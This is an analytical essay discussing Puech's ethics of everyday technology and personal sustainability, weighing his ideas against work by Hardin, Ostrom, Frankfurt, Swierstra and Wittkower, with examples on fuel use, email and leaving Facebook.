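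Suppose a driver covers 12,000 kilometres a year in a car that uses seven litres per hundred kilometres, and so burns 840 litres of fuel. If she takes Puech's advice and cuts this by a third, she saves 280 litres and about 640 kilograms of carbon dioxide. She can start tomorrow without anyone's permission, and she saves money. But if one driver in a hundred does the same and the others drive as before, total consumption falls by only a third of 1 per cent. Part of that saving may disappear, because emptier roads and slightly cheaper fuel make driving more attractive to everyone else.

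A tax also affects drivers who have never thought about the climate. In a 2004 review of the research, Phil Goodwin, Joyce Dargay and Mark Hanly found that a lasting 10 per cent rise in the price of fuel reduces consumption by about 2.5 per cent within a year and by about 6 per cent in the longer run. For voluntary cuts to match the longer-run figure, nearly one driver in five would have to use a third less fuel.

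Puech faces a collective-action objection. Drivers are in much the same position as Schelling's hockey players, since each gets the whole benefit of the petrol they burn while the harm spreads over the world's population. Puech names the American ecologist Garrett Hardin among the people who raised the alarm about the environment in the 1960s. Hardin's best-known essay, "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), attacks appeals to conscience. He thought people who restrained themselves would only leave more for those who did not, and recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

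### How Puech can reply

Puech replies in part that the driver has a reason to burn less petrol even if nobody follows her. He complains of a "double-personality syndrome", in which people have one self that talks about the planet and another that acts. A driver who believes that people burn too much petrol but keeps burning it has this problem whatever her neighbours do. This is a good answer to the question of how she should live, but it doesn't solve the problem of the atmosphere.

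He gives a better reply near the end of the paper, where he describes ethical change as "the first step toward political and institutional change", not a replacement for it. He supports this with the work of Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who studied communities that managed shared pastures, forests and fisheries for generations without selling them or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for instance, a 1517 rule let villagers send only as many cows to the common pasture as they could feed through the winter. Ostrom's cases refute the idea that people who share a resource will inevitably ruin it unless a higher authority takes charge.

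They do not show that personal ethics is enough. In Törbel, an official could fine anyone who sent too many cows, and he kept half of the fine. The villagers also knew one another and could count the cows, whereas drivers are strangers who share an atmosphere with the whole world. Puech accepts such small institutions as the next step after the ethical one. But since he accepts rules and fines that people make for themselves, he has no reason in principle to reject a petrol tax that voters choose.

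The reply then depends on which comes first. France's later experience partly supports Puech. The government introduced a carbon tax on fuel in 2014 and raised it every year until late 2018. The *gilets jaunes* (yellow vests) then blocked roads across the country and forced the government to cancel the next increase. Many protesters needed a car to get to work, and officials had done little to win their agreement.

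Stockholm, however, began with a rule. In January 2006 the city introduced a trial charge for drivers entering the centre, when only about a third of residents supported the idea. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. That September a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep the charge, and support kept growing in the following years. Puech calls a change in habits that begins with an institution only "quasi-ethical", but many of these residents came to approve of the rule after living with it.

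## The ethics of ordinary technology

Puech's interest in everyday habits also covers the use of telephones, computers and websites. *Ordinary Technoethics* (Puech, 2013), an article in the *International Journal of Technoethics*, sets out a way of thinking about them. Technoethics is the study of how to act with and through technology. The philosopher Mario Bunge proposed the subject in 1977, and it lies between the philosophy of technology and applied ethics. Puech calls his version "ordinary" because it starts from what people do with their devices. He took the word from a mid-twentieth-century dispute among English-speaking philosophers. Some wanted to construct an ideal language for science, while J. L. Austin and his allies at Oxford studied how people actually talk, for instance when they make excuses. Puech prefers Austin's approach, but complains that its masters endlessly refined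 their descriptions without reaching a usable conclusion.

### The pyramid

Philosophers commonly divide ethics into three levels. In metaethics they ask how ethics is possible at all, in normative ethics they try to formulate general rules, duties and values, and in applied ethics they then derive norms for a particular field, such as medicine, business or warfare. Puech calls this a scholastic pyramid and thinks it stops short of practice. An applied ethicist takes ready-made principles, such as respect for autonomy, and works out what they imply for the things a field deals with, such as patients and treatments. This work produces a document but doesn't address whether a nurse acts on it, and Puech asks whether someone must now invent an "applied applied ethics".

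He bases the complaint partly on what he saw as a consultant. Employees read the ethics committee's recommendations, or pretend to, pin the charter to the wall and sigh. He says that is usually all that happens, though in the United States a charter that staff had to sign may also get someone fired. A 2018 experiment supports him. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from their field. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body. The instruction had no observable effect on their decisions.

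Puech goes too far, however, when he says that there are no effects at ground level. Principles can change behaviour when somebody has the power to stop a project that violates them. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease developed. After the press exposed the study, Congress set up a commission on research ethics, which formulated three general principles. Federal rules that draw on these principles oblige researchers to show a review committee how they will obtain consent.

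The same commission's work also partly supports Puech. Albert Jonsen, one of its members, and Stephen Toulmin, who worked for it, recalled in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) that the commissioners largely agreed about particular cases and began to disagree when they gave their reasons. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that ethicists should start from cases. For a quarter of a century, then, applied ethics had been less uniformly top-down than Puech's pyramid.

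### Ethics as a mother tongue

Puech's alternative relies on Francisco Varela, a Chilean biologist who studied the mind and practised Buddhism. Varela argued that ethical action seldom begins with a judgment. Someone who sees a stranger drop a bag of oranges bends down to help before thinking of any principle. People learn such responses as they grow up, then stop noticing them. Varela therefore called ethics a skill rather than a body of knowledge. Puech adds that people now grow up among microwave ovens, telephones and cars, so many of their ethical skills concern machines.

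Puech models this kind of learning on how children learn their mother tongue. They live among people who speak, and they try things out in front of listeners who wish them well. Few become poets, but nearly all learn to speak well enough without applying rules of grammar. Academic ethics seems to Puech more like a dead language with no use outside the classroom. He hopes for "ethical natives", like the "digital natives" who grew up with computers.

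He supports the idea with two Greek words that differ in their first vowel. *Êthos*, with a long e, means character, a disposition that a person can have without showing it. *Ethos*, with a short e, means custom or habit, what a person actually does. Puech derives "ethics" from the second and concludes that values are practices. On this view, a man who praises punctuality but always arrives late does not value it. Aristotle also noticed the resemblance between the words, but he used it to argue that habit forms character, since people become just by doing just things. Character can then explain, as habit alone cannot, how people manage to act well in situations for which nobody has trained them, such as those that new devices keep producing.

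The comparison with language has a more serious weakness. If nearly all native speakers of English say something, it is correct English, but a practice can be universal and still be wrong. Puech thinks so himself. When able-bodied people crowd onto an escalator beside an empty staircase, he sees a negative image of the revolution he hopes for. His standard for judging them cannot come from the crowd's habits. He holds that people should be able to answer for what they do, and should learn satiety (being able to have enough) and frugality. These are general values of the kind that normative ethicists discuss, so Puech has kept the middle of the pyramid. He can still maintain that people do not deduce their actions from values.

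He is also inconsistent about whether people must give reasons for what they do. He keeps his ethical sense of "sustainable", which requires people to account for their actions. But towards the end of the article he says responsibility means responsiveness, not accountability, and he describes accountability as justification by discourse. Native speakers need not be able to explain their grammar, but a colleague who loses her job because of someone's careless email is entitled to an explanation.

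### Home-made skills

Puech's main influence within the philosophy of technology is Albert Borgmann, who wrote about "focal" things and practices, around which people gather and organise part of their lives. Borgmann's best-known example is the wood-burning stove, which gave a family a place to sit together and its members jobs to do, whereas central heating supplies warmth and requires nothing of them. Puech's example of a focal practice is cooking a real meal for a real dinner.

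Puech takes the notion of the vernacular from Ivan Illich, a critic of schools, hospitals and other professional institutions. The Romans used the word for what people raised or made at home and did not buy or sell. Illich extended it to skills that people practise with their neighbours and without experts, such as cooking, bringing up children and speaking the local language.

Puech extends these ideas beyond chopping wood and making marmalade to writing an email, in which he finds the same kind of skill. This stretches Illich's definition, because an email usually passes through a company's servers, and advertisements shown to the writer often fund the service. One can reasonably call the skill home-made even though the equipment is not, but the skill depends on equipment that a company can withdraw or redesign.

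Puech takes the question that is supposed to guide his ethics of ordinary technology from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt: what is really important, and what can a person do to take care of it? Puech stresses that what is important is different from what is urgent or cool. Frankfurt, however, separated this question from ethics. In *The Importance of What We Care About* he wrote that ethics deals with how people should order their relations with one another, while the question of what to care about concerns what they are to do with themselves. A man who loves vintage cars may have thought hard about what matters to him and still burn a lot of petrol. Puech therefore has to add his own concern for sustainability to get from Frankfurt's question to the answer he wants.

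### How to send a message

Puech regards the choices involved in writing an email as ethical assessments. A person may first wonder whether a phone call, text, letter or video call would be better, then consider when to send the email, to which of the recipient's addresses, how long to make it and how to sign it. People learn to make these assessments at work and at home, and as far as Puech knows, nobody learned them from school, moral lectures or pious reading.

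Suppose that on Friday evening a manager finds a bad mistake in a report that a colleague must present on Monday afternoon. If he emails her, she can choose when to read the message, but it may spoil her weekend. If he phones, he can hear how she takes the news and tell her that the mistake is easy to fix, but she has to deal with it immediately. Waiting until Monday morning would spare her the worry but might leave her too little time. Copying in the head of department would turn the correction into an accusation. A considerate manager who knows his colleague can decide what to do in a minute or so, and it is hard to imagine a code of conduct that could decide for him.

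Some of these choices are only a matter of manners, such as writing "best wishes" where "kind regards" would have been warmer. But copying in the head of department could damage the colleague's career, and the manager makes both choices in the same few seconds with the same skill. Puech holds that the decisive step in ordinary ethics is noticing that something matters ethically at all. This seems right about email, where people do more harm by not thinking than by reasoning badly.

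Puech also sees that the obligations run in both directions. Someone wearing earphones should take them out when another person speaks to her. If she leaves them in, the other person should try to talk naturally and not judge her. These conventions have shifted within a few years, and people who learned them at different times disagree. Some find an unexpected phone call friendly, while others find it intrusive. Being a "native" of one set of conventions does not help a person see that others exist.

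### "Just don't connect"

Puech wrote his passage on Facebook in 2012, when he considered the site the perfect case study. He quickly dismisses the worry about privacy, since people who open their private lives to an advertising business need not complain afterwards. The loss of time troubles him most, and he recalls the first of Seneca's letters to Lucilius, in which Seneca advises taking back one's own time. He also dislikes the obsession with status, which users measure by counting "friends", and thinks that a private company has enclosed the centre of the digital commons. His answer is never to join ("just don't connect, ever"), which he thinks is enough without a crusade or proof that Facebook is evil.

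Puech is too quick about privacy. In *Privacy as Care*, published in a collection to which Puech also contributed, Wittkower (2020) points out that people willingly give up privacy to friends and partners, and that their consent is never final. Someone who lends a friend a truck to move a sofa has not agreed to lend it whenever the friend likes. Wittkower argues that companies that want people to treat their products socially should accept similar expectations. By this standard, a person who joined a site to share photographs with her cousins can reasonably complain about what the company later did with the photographs.

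The evidence on time gives Puech more support. In an experiment published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. This freed about an hour a day for the average participant. Participants reported being slightly happier, though they knew less about the news.

Those participants were paid to leave for a month. Leaving for good can put a person at a disadvantage when everyone else stays. If the parents of a children's football team announce cancelled matches only on Facebook, the one mother who refuses to join will sometimes drive her son to an empty field, unless another parent texts her. In a 2007 essay, the researcher danah boyd quoted an 18-year-old who told her mother that people who were not on MySpace, then the leading site, did not exist. Puech relies on boyd's study of teenagers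 for his remarks about status.

Leonardo Bursztyn and three colleagues tried to measure this cost in a 2023 working paper on American college students. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others at their university kept using it, and $47 to give up Instagram. But they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to stop using TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. Many users were on these sites mainly because the others were. The driver who cuts her petrol use at least saves money, but a student who leaves Instagram loses more when more of her friends stay.

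"Just don't connect" is therefore good advice for someone whose friends and colleagues are easy to reach in other ways. But following it does not fully protect even that person, because Facebook collected data on people who had never signed up, as Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018. The advice also has not removed what Puech called a menace to the independence of the Internet, since Facebook grew from a billion monthly users in 2012 to three billion in 2023.

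A refusal achieves more when the person who refuses also offers a substitute. If the football mother volunteers to run an email list, the next parent loses much less by leaving Facebook. Law can also make Puech's advice easier to follow. The European Union's Digital Markets Act obliges Meta, Facebook's parent company, to let competing messaging services connect with WhatsApp on request, so that people can decline WhatsApp and still write to those who use it.

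### Three kinds of power

Puech ends the article by calling for four shifts: from the scholastic to the pragmatic, from the political to the ethical, from delegation to personal sustainability, and from avidity to frugality. By delegation he means leaving essentials such as time, health and education to others. He expects the changes to come from users, and cites Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT who showed how often users improve the things they buy. In one of von Hippel's cases, windsurfers in Hawaii fixed straps to their boards in 1978 to keep their feet on during jumps, and manufacturers later adopted the idea. But Zittrain's warning about locked devices applies here too, since the user of a website can change only what its owner allows.

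The shift from the political to the ethical became central to *The Ethics of Ordinary Technology* (2016), where Puech argues that philosophers need to reconsider power. He distinguishes three kinds: power to modify the outer world, which is technology and the method people try first; power over other people, which is politics and domination; and power over oneself, which is ethics and wisdom. Home heating can illustrate the distinction. A boiler gives a household power over the cold, and whoever controls the thermostat has some power over everyone else in the house. A person who puts on a sweater and finds that 19 degrees is enough has exercised power over herself.

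In practice, however, the three kinds of power are hard to separate. Wittkower cites the collection's editor, Heather Wiltse, on newspaper reports of abusive men who kept control of the "smart" lights, thermostats and music in homes where their former partners were living. A woman in that position needs the password, and perhaps help from the police, not more self-mastery. An ethics that begins with power over oneself suits people whose main trouble with a device is their own use of it.

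In the same book Puech holds that the feel of machines, such as the fluid movement of a smartphone's interface or the familiar noise of an old vacuum cleaner, can have moral significance and sometimes give the self ethical resources. Someone attached to a noisy old vacuum cleaner has a reason to repair it, and may do so more reliably than someone who has only read that repair is good for the planet. Puech's view separates him from critics who see a device as at best a convenience.

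### Living without confrontation

Declining Facebook without campaigning against it is an example of what Puech called, in his 2015 paper, a non-confrontational art of living. He understands this art as a kind of virtuosity in existing, which belongs to practical wisdom. Swierstra (2015), in *Does an Old Art Suffice for New Problems?*, summarises Puech's argument before criticising it. According to the argument, the abundance and convenience of modern life leave the self indecisive and lost. Fighting technology does not solve this, since people and their artifacts shape one another. Puech argues that people should instead select some artifacts, adapt to them and turn them to their own purposes, acting for positive reasons such as sustainability. Critics first judged technologies politically and then ethically, and Puech adds a third approach, "existential awareness".

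Swierstra doubts that everyone has this problem, and suspects that the people lost amid abundance are mostly middle or upper class. He also doubts that disruption is bad, since people travel to disrupt their routines and learn from it. His sharpest criticism is that Puech's remedy does not fit the problem he describes. Puech starts with people who accept too much technology, but then recommends non-confrontation, which looks like advice for people who oppose it.

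Puech can answer this last objection with the Facebook case. Someone who closes an account has stopped accepting too much without starting a fight, so the same advice can serve both the heavy user and the angry critic. The distinction between positive and negative reasons is harder to defend, because a man may leave Facebook both because it wastes his evenings and because he wants to spend them with his children.

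Swierstra also wonders whether Buddhism, one of Puech's sources, encourages people to adapt too readily. He suggests that it taught them to adapt to a world they could not control, whereas technology has made much of the world controllable and people therefore responsible for it. He says that growing one's own vegetables may be satisfying but will not solve climate change. He wants people's everyday tinkering with devices to inform ethical assessment and political decisions, not replace them.

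This is fair to Puech's slogan about bypassing the system, but less fair to Buddhism. In his 2013 article, Puech cites the Thai Buddhist Sulak Sivaraksa, who criticised the military government and fled abroad in 1991 after the authorities charged him with insulting the monarchy. Sivaraksa's Buddhism involves a good deal of confrontation. Puech adopts the tradition's attention to small things and unremarkable moments, and its humility in the face of reality, but leaves out most of its politics.

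### Wisdom without heroes

Puech thinks the wisdom that modern societies let lapse cannot return in its old heroic form, in which the sage was an exceptional being. On his account, the harm comes from countless small acts by ordinary people, so a few sages will not prevent it. He therefore looks in several traditions for figures who are good without being extraordinary.

Puech calls the *junzi* of Confucian thought, a term translated as "gentleman" or "exemplary person", an ordinary performer of ethics and says that everyone can be one. In the *Analects*, Confucius does place the *junzi* below the sage, which supports Puech's reading, but he sets a higher standard than Puech does, saying that he has not yet managed to live as one himself. The Confucian tradition supports Puech more strongly on manners. Confucians hold that people form themselves through ritual, which includes how they greet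 a guest or sit at table, and the *Analects* devotes most of a chapter to such details of Confucius's own conduct. A Confucian would not find it odd to treat the way a person signs an email as part of ethics.

The Stoic counterpart is Seneca's *proficiens*, the person who is making progress. Older Stoics compared such people to a man just below the surface of the sea, who drowns as surely as one at the bottom. Seneca, who counted himself among those still learning, distinguished several stages of progress and wrote his letters to help a friend through them. Puech adds the Stoic notion of *askesis*, or training, which he likens to daily gymnastics. In his scheme, taking the stairs is *askesis* as well as physical exercise.

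Puech wants to combine these sources into concepts strong enough to match science and technology. But the sources may agree only because he has removed what made them distinct. A Confucian learns through roles, such as daughter or official, and owes different things to different people. A Stoic tries to want only what depends on himself, and many Buddhists deny that there is a lasting self to train. All three might tell a man to put his phone away at dinner, but for different reasons, which would matter if his elderly father were likely to call.

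In *Wisdom in the technosphere* (2018), Puech presents the mixture as deliberate pluralism. He argues that because the technological revolution crosses cultural boundaries, philosophy needs new "software" that does the same. He also draws on two schools of academic ethics. Care ethicists begin with the needs of particular people who depend on one another, which suits the case of the father and the telephone. Virtue ethicists begin with character, the *êthos* that Puech had set aside five years earlier in favour of habit. He has good reason to bring it back, because a person with only well-trained habits would not know what to do with a new device.
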